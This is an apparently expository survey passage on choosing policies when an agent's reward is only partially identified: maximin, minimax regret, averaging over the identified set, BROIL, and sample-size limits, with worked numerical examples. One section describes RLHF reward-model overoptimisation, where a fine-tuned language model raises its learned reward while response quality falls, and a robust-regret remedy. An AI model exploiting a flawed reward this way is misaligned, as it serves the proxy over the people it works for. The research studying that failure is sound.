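In one of their examples, there are two routes and two possible reward functions. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one function and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If the expert may fall short of the best route by up to 25, both functions fit the expert's choice, and maximin selects the bottom route because it guarantees 90. Apprenticeship learning, which requires a policy at least as good as the expert's under every possible reward function, would have to copy the top route.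 If the agent must pick one route, minimax regret also selects the bottom one, which loses at most 10, while the top route loses up to 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that an agent can find the maximin policy in polynomial time if it can solve ordinary MDPs in polynomial time. Their exact method is slow, so they also give a simpler one based on a repeated game. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the sum of the reward functions chosen so far, and an opponent finds the reward function that gives the sum of the policies so far the lowest value. Each player adds a little random noise to its sum before choosing. After T rounds, picking at random among the policies from all rounds gives a worst-case value within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible.

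In one experiment, the expert moved through a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth. The maximin agent preferred the same terrains as the expert and avoided the new one. The demonstrations gave no information about the fifth terrain, so its weight could always be −1, and the agent would have avoided it just as much if it had been the best terrain in the grid.

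A second experiment used a cart balancing a pole, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right. The agent stayed in a narrow strip between the blocks when its only expert had faced just the blue block and kept to the right. When Huang and colleagues added an expert who moved freely past the yellow block, the agent ranged further to the right.

### Computing a minimax-regret policy

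A policy's largest regret is the maximum of J*(r) − d·r over the set. Because J*(r) is convex, regret is largest at a corner of the polytope. But regret may have many local peaks, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of unknown rewards. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem.

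Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of threats, each a reward function paired with the policy that is best under it. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the threats on the list. A harder program, with binary variables, then finds the threat that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no greater than the policy's regret against the threats already listed, the policy is the solution. Otherwise, the new threat is added to the list and the process repeats.

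For C and the gamble, suppose the list starts with y = 0.6, where the gamble is best. The agent delivers the gamble and has no regret against that threat. The threat that then causes the most regret is y = 1, with a regret of 0.25, so it joins the list. The best response to both threats is to deliver C with probability 0.625. No other value of y then causes more regret than 0.094, so the search ends.

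The search for the worst threat takes nearly all the computing time. Regan and Boutilier found that letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error in the minimax regret well under 10 per cent.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) later used the fact that a threat's policy must be optimal for some reward function in the set. Their method first lists all such policies, then solves one small linear program for each. On environments with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the original method, not counting the time to make the list. The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers in the reward are unknown. The table gives averages over 20 random environments with 64 states.

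| Unknown numbers in the reward | Policies on the list | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

When the reward depended on two features, going from 4 to 64 states lengthened the list only from about 3 policies to 11. Assuming a simple form for the reward therefore makes the calculation easier and also shrinks the identified set. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) offers a faster way to find the policies. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier accept that the full list is usually too long and keep a partial one, which they revise as the person answers questions.

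### Reporting a single reward

A designer who must provide a single reward function does best in the worst case by choosing the Chebyshev centre of the set of reward functions consistent with the data. This is the function whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. It can lie outside the set, in which case the data rule it out as the true reward function.

This can happen because the centre is a compromise between reward functions, and a compromise need not fit the data even when each of those functions does. If the set contains only two reward functions, the centre is halfway between them and so outside the set. A convex set contains all such averages, but its centre can still lie outside it under some measures of distance, including the one in the earlier example, the largest gap in any one reward. If the convex set is also closed and we measure distance in the ordinary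 straight-line way, the centre is always inside it, because moving from an outside point to the nearest point of the set brings us closer to every member.

A designer who reports a single reward also gives up the chance to hedge. If the designer reports y = 0.8, the centre of the interval from 0.6 to 1, the machine will always deliver C, with a largest regret of 0.15. Reporting 0.75 would make the machine indifferent between C and the gamble, but would not make it choose C five times in eight, the mix that lowers the largest regret to 0.094. To get that mix, the designer has to give the machine either the policy itself or the whole set of possible rewards.

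### Regret in language-model fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model on human feedback usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If training goes on long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) address this in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by minimising the largest regret over a set of reward functions around the learned one.

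For each prompt, this method allows the true scores to differ from the learned scores by a total of at most δ, summed over all possible responses. Unlike an identified set, the resulting set contains every reward function near the learned one, whether or not it fits the data, and none further away. In the earlier example of a judge who sees only a log, values of 6 and 4 for a successful installation, with error messages on and off, fit the answers just as well as 0 and 10. A set with δ = 2 around (6, 4) leaves out (0, 10). The method can therefore protect against moderate errors in the learned reward, but not in general against failures of identification.

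The simple shape of their set avoids the usual computational difficulty. Suppose the model gives response i with probability p_i, and that its learned score is s_i. To make the model's expected score as low as possible, an opponent would spend all of δ on lowering the score of the most likely response. The lowest value is

Σ p_i s_i − δ × (the largest p_i).

To make regret as large as possible, the opponent would instead raise the score of a response that the model should have given more often. Raising s_i by δ increases the regret of not always giving response i by δ(1 − p_i), so the largest regret is

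max over i of [ s_i + δ(1 − p_i) ] − Σ p_i s_i.

Suppose three responses have learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. Maximin gives the top two responses a probability of 0.5 each, even though one scores higher. Minimax regret gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong, the minimax-regret policy is at least as good under the true reward as the maximin policy for the same δ.

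A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice the method adds a bonus, estimated from a sample of responses, to the learned reward. It sets the initial size of δ by comparing the learned reward with a stronger reward model on a few prompts, and increases δ as the language model moves away from its starting point.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. They scored the results with a separate reward model, which they did not use as a training reward. The table gives the highest improvement in that model's score during training, averaged over five runs, and the improvement in the learned reward at the same point. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods that treat the learned reward as correct.

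| Method | Judge's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Minimax regret, basic version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full version did best, and maximin did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. But the basic version, which gives the whole bonus to a single sampled response, did not beat PPO or GRPO, so the gain depends on the refinements as well as on regret. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to tune the method's settings. No people rated the responses, and the language model was very small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether users of a large model would notice a difference.

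### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Regan and Boutilier call maximin conservative, and their simulations support them. In 20 random environments where the agent could also ask about the rewards, policies chosen by minimax regret lost much less under the true reward than those chosen by maximin. (Some of the difference may come from the questions, which also depended on the rule in some of the tests.)

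Whether caution is a fault depends on what the bounds describe. Suppose a robot can cross an unknown patch of ground, worth anything from −1 to 1, or take a detour worth −0.3. A maximin robot takes the detour. The largest possible regret is 0.7 for crossing (if the patch is worth −1) and 1.3 for the detour (if the patch is worth 1). Minimax regret therefore favours crossing, because it treats a missed benefit the same as a harm of equal size. If the patch could be as bad as −10, minimax regret would favour the detour, but a robot that could randomise under this rule would still cross about 12 per cent of the time. A designer who mainly wants to prevent damage has good reason to prefer maximin here, as Huang and colleagues do.

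Another awkward property of minimax regret is that an option the agent doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose there is a fifth outcome, E, whose value falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 as y rises from 0.6 to 1. If the agent must pick a single option, C's largest regret rises from 0.15 to 0.3, because E would have been much better at y = 0.6. The gamble's largest regret is still 0.25 and E's is 0.7, so adding E makes the agent switch from C to the gamble. Maximin avoids this because each option's lowest value doesn't depend on the other options.

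A designer who finds maximin too cautious can also give up some of its protection. In an earlier paper, Xu and Mannor show how to compute all the best compromises between performance under a best guess of the reward and performance in the worst case, when only the rewards are uncertain. If the best guess is y = 0.8, delivering C with probability p has an expected value of 0.75 + 0.05p under the best guess and 0.75 − 0.15p in the worst case. Each gain of 0.01 under the best guess therefore lowers the worst-case value by 0.03, and the designer still has to decide whether to accept that trade.

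More data is often a better remedy, as with the second expert in the cart experiment. Without it, the choice can depend on a single extreme member of the set. If the person's answers had put y between 0.45 and 1, C's largest regret would have been 0.3, and an agent that had to pick one option by minimax regret would have chosen the gamble, even if values near 0.45 seemed very unlikely. Lazzati and Metelli think minimax regret can be too conservative for this kind of problem and prefer to average over the set.

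## Choosing by an average over the set

An agent that averages over the identified set gives each reward function r a fixed weight w(r), with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the policy with the lowest average regret. Suppose that, in the choice between C and the gamble, the weights are uniform over the triangle y ≥ x ≥ 0.6 that the person's two answers left. The average of y is then the average of its values at the three corners, (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.87. The gamble is worth 0.75, so the agent delivers C.

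That calculation compared values and ignored regret, but the two comparisons always agree. The average regret of policy π is

Σ w(r) [J*(r) − J(π; r)] = Σ w(r) J*(r) − Σ w(r) J(π; r),

with integrals in place of sums if the set is continuous. The first term on the right averages the best attainable values. It is the same whichever policy the agent chooses, so it cannot affect the choice. Because return is linear in the reward, the second term equals J(π; r̄), where r̄ = Σ w(r) r is the average reward. Minimising average regret is therefore ordinary planning with r̄. Lazzati and Metelli, who adapt the proof from a 2007 paper by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, show that this remains true when the policy must also keep some cost within a budget. In the example, the average regret is 0.007 for C and 0.124 for the gamble, and the difference of 0.117 is also the difference between their average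 values.

Averaging over the set avoids several difficulties of worst-case rules. The agent solves one planning problem and never needs to randomise, because a mixture's average regret lies between the average regrets of its parts. Adding the fifth outcome, E, cannot change how C compares with the gamble. The length of the scale still matters. If the gamble were worth 0.86 with D at 0 and A at 1, C would be better on average. If we set C to 1 instead of A, the same gamble would be worth 1.005 on average, and the agent would choose it.

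### Where the weights come from

The data cannot determine the relative weights of reward functions inside the identified set. By Bayes' rule, a reward function's weight after seeing the data is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability it gives the data. All members of the set give the data the same probability, so their relative weights never change. A researcher who initially thinks the first gym reward is three times as likely as the second will still think so after a lifetime of records. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) points out that decisions based on such weights continue to depend on them however large the sample is.

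Uniform weights may look like a way of assuming nothing, but there are many ways to be uniform, even on the triangle.

| How we spread the weight | Average of y |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the triangle | 0.87 |
| Evenly over x from 0.6 to 1, then over y from x to 1 | 0.90 |
| Evenly over y from 0.6 to 1, then over x from 0.6 to y | 0.80 |

All three favour C over a gamble worth 0.75. If the gamble were worth 0.85, the third would favour the gamble.

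For rewards in an MDP, Ramachandran and Amir proposed uniform weights over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that these weights make some policies more likely than others. Their example has the same structure as the following choice. A person lives in a village with one job and can move permanently to a town with two. They are so patient that the move itself doesn't matter to them, so they want whichever job is best. A policy states whether to move and which job to take in town, so there are four policies. Under uniform weights, each of the three jobs is best with probability 1/3. The two policies of staying in the village share one of those thirds, so each gets 1/6 of the weight, while each policy of moving gets 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli think that weights expressing no knowledge should give each policy 1/4.

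The cube has a similar effect when the person makes random errors. Suppose a person with λ = 1 repeatedly chooses between two actions. The difference between the two rewards must equal the log odds of the choices, so the consistent rewards form a line segment inside the cube. The segment is longest when the person chooses each action half the time. It is about a third shorter if they choose one action twice as often as the other. If they choose one action more than 88 per cent of the time, the cube contains no consistent reward.

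Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with limits on the values V(s) and gaps g(s, a) that make up every reward consistent with optimal behaviour. Each V(s) ranges over an interval centred on zero, and each g(s, a) ranges from zero to a fixed limit. Converting values and gaps into rewards stretches volume by an amount that depends on the policy, so they adjust the interval for V to cancel the stretching. Every policy that takes one fixed action in each state then has the same total weight. For the two models of random error, the same approach gives equal weight to all policies whose probabilities are not too close to zero.

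Equal weights on policies are also an assumption about people. They imply that half of all villagers stay, however many jobs the town has. If the jobs are unrelated, a town with nine jobs should attract nine villagers in ten, as the cube predicts. Lazzati and Metelli describe their weights as a mathematical tool for compromising between optimism and pessimism, and do not claim that people's rewards follow those weights. They also show that the equality can fail in a new environment, which is where the machine will use the reward.

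### The average reward in closed form

With these weights, the average reward (which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid) has a simple formula. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. For an optimal person, each unknown gap averages half its limit. Under the models of random error, the choice frequencies already determine the gaps. After adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, neither of which affects the best policy here, the average rewards are as follows.

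| Model of behaviour | Average reward for taking action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the person takes a, 0 if they take another action, 1/k if they never visit s and there are k actions |
| Maximum causal entropy | The log of the probability that the person takes a |
| Boltzmann-rational | The same log, minus the log of the most likely action's probability |

The last two rows assume that the person visits every state. None of the formulas uses the transition probabilities, so a researcher can estimate the average reward from records of behaviour alone.

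The gym-goer joins with probability 0.27 when out and quits with probability 0.27 when a member. Under maximum causal entropy, the average reward is −0.31 for staying out or remaining a member and −1.31 for joining or quitting. Adding 0.31 to each gives 0, 0, −1 and −1, which is halfway between the two gym rewards. A machine planning with this reward would be indifferent between making the person a member for life and keeping them out for life. The person's behaviour doesn't support this indifference, which comes from weights that treat the values of the two states symmetrically.

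Setting V to zero everywhere means that the person is equally well off in every state, whether stuck in traffic or already at home. Suppose the person is optimal, always takes the same action in a given state, and visits every state. The average reward is then 1 for repeating the person's old action and 0 for anything else. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy under this reward in a new environment is to repeat the person's actions, whatever the new transition probabilities are, unless a cost constraint prevents it. If the driver always turned left at the station and roadworks now send left-turning traffic on a long detour, the machine will still turn left. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for a Boltzmann-rational person, in which the machine repeats the person's most likely actions.

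The simulations show the same tendency. In a grid of 100 cells, an expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The machine then acted in a second grid, where each direction command moved it the opposite way. It tried to replay the expert's commands in the cells the expert had visited. Its behaviour closely resembled a policy chosen to match the expert's frequencies of states and actions as nearly as possible, except that the machine gave every visited cell equal weight. The simulations illustrate what the method does, but do not test whether an expert with a known aim would have liked the result.

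This is disappointing because the main reason for inferring a reward function was to do better than copying when circumstances change. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had already found in 2017 that the maximum causal entropy version could lead to errors in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli reply that it minimises average regret when no further assumptions are available. That is true for their weights, but other weights would give a different average reward and possibly a different policy.

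### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function directly instead of inferring one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The environments the engineer had in mind contain no lava, so the robot would behave the same there whatever weight the reward put on lava. The identified set therefore includes rewards that penalise lava heavily and rewards that don't penalise it at all.

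Their model of behaviour is another version of the exponential rule. The engineer writes a reward function with probability proportional to

exp(β × the true expected return of the behaviour it produces in the training environment),

where a larger β means a more careful engineer. Combining this with initial weights gives new weights on the possible true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have planned with the average, but they object that doing so throws away the uncertainty they had worked to represent. Their robot instead draws a sample of reward functions and maximises its lowest return over the sample.

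This rule is less strict than maximin over the whole set, because the sample will usually miss reward functions with very little weight. It becomes stricter as the sample grows. If we draw three points uniformly from the triangle in the four-outcome example, the lowest y is about 0.78 on average, so the agent would often deliver C. With ten points, the average lowest y is about 0.71, which is below the value of the gamble.

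The robot's choices, like maximin's, also depend on where zero is set on each reward function's scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting it and got the best results by measuring returns relative to typical behaviour in the training environment, probably because the test environments were similar to it.

In their experiment, lava covered 5 per cent of each test map and none of the training map. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings. Both did worse when the engineer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*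 (2018) applies the same model of the designer to several written rewards, one for each environment, but returns to planning with the average.

### Trading the average against the worst tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious to be. Their method, BROIL, maximises

μ × (average value) + (1 − μ) × (average value over the worst tail),

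where μ is between 0 and 1. The tail might be the worst 5 per cent of the weight. Its average value is the conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. With μ = 1, the agent plans with the average reward. With μ = 0 and a very small tail, it comes close to maximin.

C's value averages 0.87 over the triangle, but only 0.66 over the worst 5 per cent of the weight. The gamble has a value of 0.75 on both measures. The agent therefore delivers C if μ is above about 0.44 and the gamble if it is below.

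BROIL is fairly easy to compute because the tail average equals

max over σ of [ σ − (average shortfall below σ)/(share of weight in the tail) ].

The best σ is the threshold at which the tail begins. For a finite sample of reward functions, the agent can choose σ and the occupancy measure together by solving a single linear program. Brown and colleagues solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities.

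In one experiment, a policy decided when to replace parts in ageing factory machines. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing was cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy never replaced parts with μ = 1, but with μ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved results in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Brown and colleagues chose the cost distributions themselves, so the example shows the trade-off but doesn't establish how large it would be in a real factory.

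In a second experiment, a demonstrator crossed white cells, avoided red ones and left the grid. The agent then had to get out of a corner the demonstrator never entered, where the shortest route crossed red cells. An agent that planned with the average reward took that route. So did a fully cautious agent that considered only its own return, because a longer walk over white cells might also earn a low return. An equally cautious agent that measured its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided the red cells entirely. As with the choice between maximin and minimax regret, the designer has to decide which quantity the agent should be cautious about, as well as how cautious it should be.

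BROIL did better than two earlier methods on both the average and the tail. But Brown and colleagues measured performance under the same weights that BROIL had optimised, which gave it an advantage. They warn that the method does not guarantee safety.

### Averaging only over what the data inform

BROIL treats all uncertainty about the reward alike. Christensen and colleagues average over the quantities that data can reveal, such as choice frequencies, and take the worst case over the identified set that those quantities determine:

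1. For each plausible value of the quantities that data can reveal, find the identified set and each option's largest regret over it.
2. Average each option's largest regret over those plausible values, and choose the option with the lowest average.

Suppose the researcher knows that the upper bound on y is 1 and thinks the lower bound is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.6. The largest regret of C is 0.3 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, which averages 0.225. The gamble's largest regret is 0.25 in both cases, so an agent that minimizes the average delivers C. An agent that minimizes the largest regret across both cases would choose the gamble, because 0.25 is less than 0.3.

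The plausible values can come from a Bayesian posterior or from repeatedly resampling the data. Christensen and colleagues prove that all reasonable starting weights on these values lead to equivalent decisions in large samples. The rule is the same as averaging with the least favourable weights inside each identified set, so the researcher does not have to choose those weights.

They apply it to whether a government should offer job training to young Germans, using 14 randomised trials from various countries. They assume that the effect in Germany differs from the effect in each trial by at most a constant times the difference between the two populations. This gives 14 intervals, and the German effect must lie in all of them. With the constant from an earlier study, the intervals have no point in common, so they multiply the constant by ten.

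For young women, Christensen and colleagues' rule recommended training, and so did a simpler rule that treats the trial estimates as exact. For young men, Christensen and colleagues' rule recommended training but the simpler rule recommended against it. The lower bound on the effect is the highest of 14 numbers. The top two estimates were −0.319, from an American trial, and −0.330, from a Brazilian one, and the typical standard error was 0.034. With estimates this close, either true value could be the higher one, so the higher value is, on average, above both estimates. Allowing for sampling error therefore raised the lower bound, which made the possible harm from training look smaller.

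Christensen and colleagues prove that ignoring this effect is inefficient by their criterion, which averages over what the data can reveal. Guarding against the worst case in what the data can reveal, too, would require a different rule. Christensen and colleagues know of no exact solution to that problem, even for a yes-or-no treatment, when the bounds come from data and the decision-maker may not randomise.

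### What each rule guarantees, and to whom

Minimax regret guarantees that each person loses at most 0.15 here if the agent delivers C, whereas the average gives a guarantee only for a population as a whole. If the agent serves many people whose rewards are spread evenly over the triangle, delivering C to all of them is better than the gamble by an average of 0.117 per person, though about 14 per cent of them would have been better off with the gamble. Adding their losses to other people's gains assumes that the distance from D to A matters equally to everyone.

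When the machine serves only one person, the average regret is the loss a designer should expect for that person, provided the weights reflect how likely the designer thinks each reward function is to be theirs. Lazzati and Metelli do not require their weights to reflect anyone's beliefs. If the weights reflect neither beliefs nor how common each reward function is in a population, a low average regret does not predict how much anyone will lose.

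Averaging can also accept a small chance of disaster. Suppose a patch of ground is worth 1 with a weight of 99 per cent and −100 with a weight of 1 per cent. Its average is −0.01, so a robot that averages will cross it to avoid a detour worth −0.3. This is sensible for a vacuum cleaner that crosses thousands of carpets and whose rewards measure minor inconveniences. If −100 stands for running someone over, the person in the road has little reason to accept the average, and BROIL with a low μ or a worst-case rule is easier to defend. But a robot using a worst-case rule would take the detour even if the weight on −100 were one in a billion, and a car using such a rule would never merge onto a busy road.

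The case for averaging is strongest when the weights come from evidence about other people. A designer who knew how much a thousand other gym-goers valued membership could reasonably use those values to set the weights for a new gym-goer. The designer would have to learn those values from something like stated comparisons, because records of joining and quitting leave the same potential unknown for each person.

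## Working with limited data: errors in the set and the next question to ask

Most of the calculations so far have assumed unlimited data, but even a thousand gym-goers are only a sample. From a sample, a researcher can only estimate the identified set. An agent that can still question the person must also decide what to ask and when to stop.

### How far an estimated set is from the true one

Suppose a person prefers B to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A, so that x ≥ 0.6. The researcher has to estimate that chance from past runs of the gamble and puts it at 0.57, so the estimated set, x ≥ 0.57, is slightly too large.

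Metelli and colleagues measure this kind of error with the Hausdorff distance. The distance between two reward functions is the largest gap in any single reward, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the closest member of the other set. Here it is 0.03, because a reward function with x = 0.57 is 0.03 away from the true set. The measure has to include distances from both sets, because an estimate that contains only x = y = 1 lies inside the true set but is a distance of 1 from the member with x = 0.6 and y = 0.

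Metelli and colleagues prove a lower limit on the data needed to get this distance down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their researcher already knows the person's policy, and learns the transition probabilities by picking a state, an action and a time step and observing what comes next. With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, there is at least one problem on which any method needs an average of at least

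(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 134,000. Halving ε multiplies the figure by four. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the researcher can pool the samples, and the limit falls to about 13,400.

The hard problems in the proof show why so many samples are necessary. In one, the person always takes the same road, but another road is slightly more likely to lead to a certain place. If the person values that place, something about their usual road must make up for the lower odds. To find the rewards that fit, the researcher must learn which road is more likely to lead there. The number of samples needed to detect a small difference in probability is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. An error in the estimated odds also matters more when many steps remain.

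Metelli and colleagues show that sampling every combination equally often is enough, and that the number of samples grows at the same rate as the lower limit, apart from logarithmic factors. But the constants are very different. For the numbers above, their guarantee requires tens of billions of samples, so the theory doesn't establish how many are needed in practice.

Assumptions that shrink the set can also make it harder to estimate. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road, which is clear 50.1 per cent of the time, rather than the motorway, which is clear 50 per cent. If rewards depend only on whether the road is clear, a clear road must be at least as good as a jammed one. A researcher who estimates 49.9 per cent for the coast road will conclude the opposite, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is 1. If rewards can also depend on which road the driver takes,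 the same error barely changes the set, because a tiny preference for the coast road explains the choice. Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the transition probabilities always have small effects when rewards can vary freely with the state, action and time. They give counterexamples for three common restrictions on rewards, including the requirement that the person's action be best by some minimum margin.

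### When the researcher has only records

Often a researcher can't choose what to sample and must use existing records. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that even unlimited records may then not be enough to learn the identified set. We can learn about a person's rewards from an action they avoided only if we know where it would have led, and we can't learn that from records in which nobody took it.

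Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose learning two other sets. The inner set contains the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour under every transition model consistent with the records. The outer set contains those that fit under at least one such model. The identified set lies between them, and they prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same records.

Suppose the person, who knows the odds, takes B instead of a gamble between A and D, and the researcher doesn't know the chance of A.

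| Records of other people taking the gamble | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| None | x = 1 | x from 0 to 1 |
| 1,000 runs, of which 600 gave A | x ≥ 0.63 | x ≥ 0.57 |
| Unlimited | x ≥ 0.6 | x ≥ 0.6 |

The middle row allows a margin of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Without this margin, if 620 of the 1,000 runs had given A, the researcher would have concluded that x ≥ 0.62 and wrongly excluded a person with x = 0.61. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO includes such margins, so that with high probability every member of its inner set fits and its outer set leaves out nothing that fits. This guarantee can require many more records when tasks are long, because it includes a term that grows with H⁶.

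PIRLO can also check a proposed reward function. In the middle row, at the chosen level of confidence, x = 0.7 fits, x = 0.5 doesn't, and x = 0.6 remains undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this check on recorded highway driving.

Records of the person alone are much less useful. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, every reward function in the inner set makes the immediate reward for that action at least as high as for any other. For example, suppose someone puts up with paperwork to join a gym. Judging only from their own records, staying out might also have made them a member, and then they would have joined only if joining was immediately no worse than staying out. The researcher therefore can't be sure that this person sacrificed anything for a later benefit. The restriction disappears once the researcher knows that the avoided action leads somewhere different,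 and in this case common sense is enough to know that.

### Grading rewards by how well they fit

A large number of states can make the set of possible rewards hard to determine, even if the researcher can sample at will. Imagine a city with a million junctions, where an optimal driver turns left or right at each. Turning left is worth θ everywhere, turning right is worth 0, and θ is between −1 and 1. If the driver turns left at every junction, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If they turn right at even one junction and left at the rest, they must be indifferent, so θ is 0. A researcher who has seen the driver turn left at 999,999 junctions still can't tell which of these two sets is correct.

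*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses this construction to prove that any method of learning the identified set may need at least as many observations of the person's choices as there are states. Assuming a simple form for the reward doesn't avoid this requirement, because the example has only one unknown number.

Their solution is to stop treating fit as a yes-or-no matter. They grade each reward function r by

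J*(r) − J(π; r),

which is the regret of the person's own policy, π, under r. The identified set for an optimal person contains the reward functions with a grade of exactly zero. If the driver is equally likely to be at any junction and makes one turn, a single right turn gives θ = 1 a grade of one millionth, so missing that junction makes almost no difference.

In another of their examples, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward function that assigns 1 to the cake and 0.99 to the muffin has a grade of 0.01. If it assigned 0 to the muffin instead, its grade would be 1. The identified set excludes both functions, although the first fits the choice much better.

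The algorithm CATY-IRL estimates J*(r) by exploring the environment and J(π; r) by averaging the returns in the person's records. It accepts r if the estimated grade is below a threshold. If every estimated grade is accurate to within ε, lowering the threshold by ε ensures that every accepted reward function belongs in the set, and raising it by ε ensures that none in the set are missed. When the environment and reward are linear in d known features, the number of exploratory runs needed at a fixed level of confidence grows with H⁵d²/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of states.

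The same three researchers had introduced the idea in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024). They proved that, without features to simplify the problem, no method can need fewer runs than CATY-IRL in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that the identified set itself can be learned in large linear environments if the researcher already knows the person's policy in every state, so the difficulty comes from choices the researcher hasn't seen.

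A reward function with a good grade can still be unsafe to use. A machine that planned with the muffin at 0.99 and the cake at 1 would serve cake, which the person may detest. The grade measures only how the muffin compares with the best alternative under the reward function being graded, so Lazzati and colleagues give an equally good grade to one that makes soup the best choice and cake worthless.

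### Confidence intervals around the bounds

Bounds on a quantity have sampling error when they are estimated from a sample. Kalouptsidi and colleagues allow for this error by testing every possible value of the quantity. For each value, they look for the payoffs that best fit the estimated choice frequencies while satisfying their assumptions and producing that value. Values between the estimated bounds fit exactly, and the confidence interval also includes values outside the bounds if their misfit is small enough to be due to chance.

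To judge how small the gap must be, researchers often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the original size from their own data. It is unreliable here because of assumptions such as "the entry cost is not negative". The size of the gap depends on whether such a limit actually restricts the answer, and full-sized samples repeat any chance pattern in the data that made it appear to. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead draw much smaller samples, in which that pattern is minor compared with ordinary sampling error, and adjust for the difference in size. They recommend drawing N^(2/3) firms from a data set of N, which is 16 for their 64 Colombian fabric makers.

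The intervals change how much we can credit to the assumptions. The table gives the gain in export revenue per peso spent on the entry subsidy, under the same three steps of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Estimated bounds | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6.06 to 13.19 | 4.91 to 14.04 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 7.86 to 12.87 | 5.73 to 13.98 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 8.88 to 9.36 | 4.96 to 13.58 |

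The full set of assumptions narrows the estimated bounds from a width of 7.13 to 0.48, but narrows the confidence interval only from 9.13 to 8.62. Nearly all the uncertainty left after all three steps is sampling error, so data on more firms would help a great deal. Under step 1 alone, most of the uncertainty would remain however many firms the researchers observed.

### Removing volume or removing regret

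An agent that can question the person has more control over its data than a researcher who has only records. It can choose the question likely to remove the largest part of the identified set, or the one that will most reduce the largest possible regret from its decision.

In the four-outcome example, the person's answers have narrowed the possible values of x and y to the triangle y ≥ x ≥ 0.6, which has an area of 0.08. The agent must deliver either C or a gamble worth 0.75. If it asked nothing more, it would deliver C, and its regret would be at most 0.15.

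| Question | Answer | Area left | Largest regret after the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, or a gamble with a 0.75 chance of A? | C | 0.069 | 0 |
| C, or a gamble with a 0.75 chance of A? | The gamble | 0.011 | 0 |
| B, or a gamble with a 0.717 chance of A? | B | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| B, or a gamble with a 0.717 chance of A? | The gamble | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The question about B halves the area whatever the answer. But if the person chooses the gamble, x and y could still both be 0.6, so delivering C could lose 0.15. The question about C may remove only a seventh of the area, yet it always settles the decision.

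Removing volume makes more sense when the agent doesn't know what it will have to decide. Even after the person has said that C is better than the 0.75 gamble, x could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so the agent could later choose badly between B and some other gamble.

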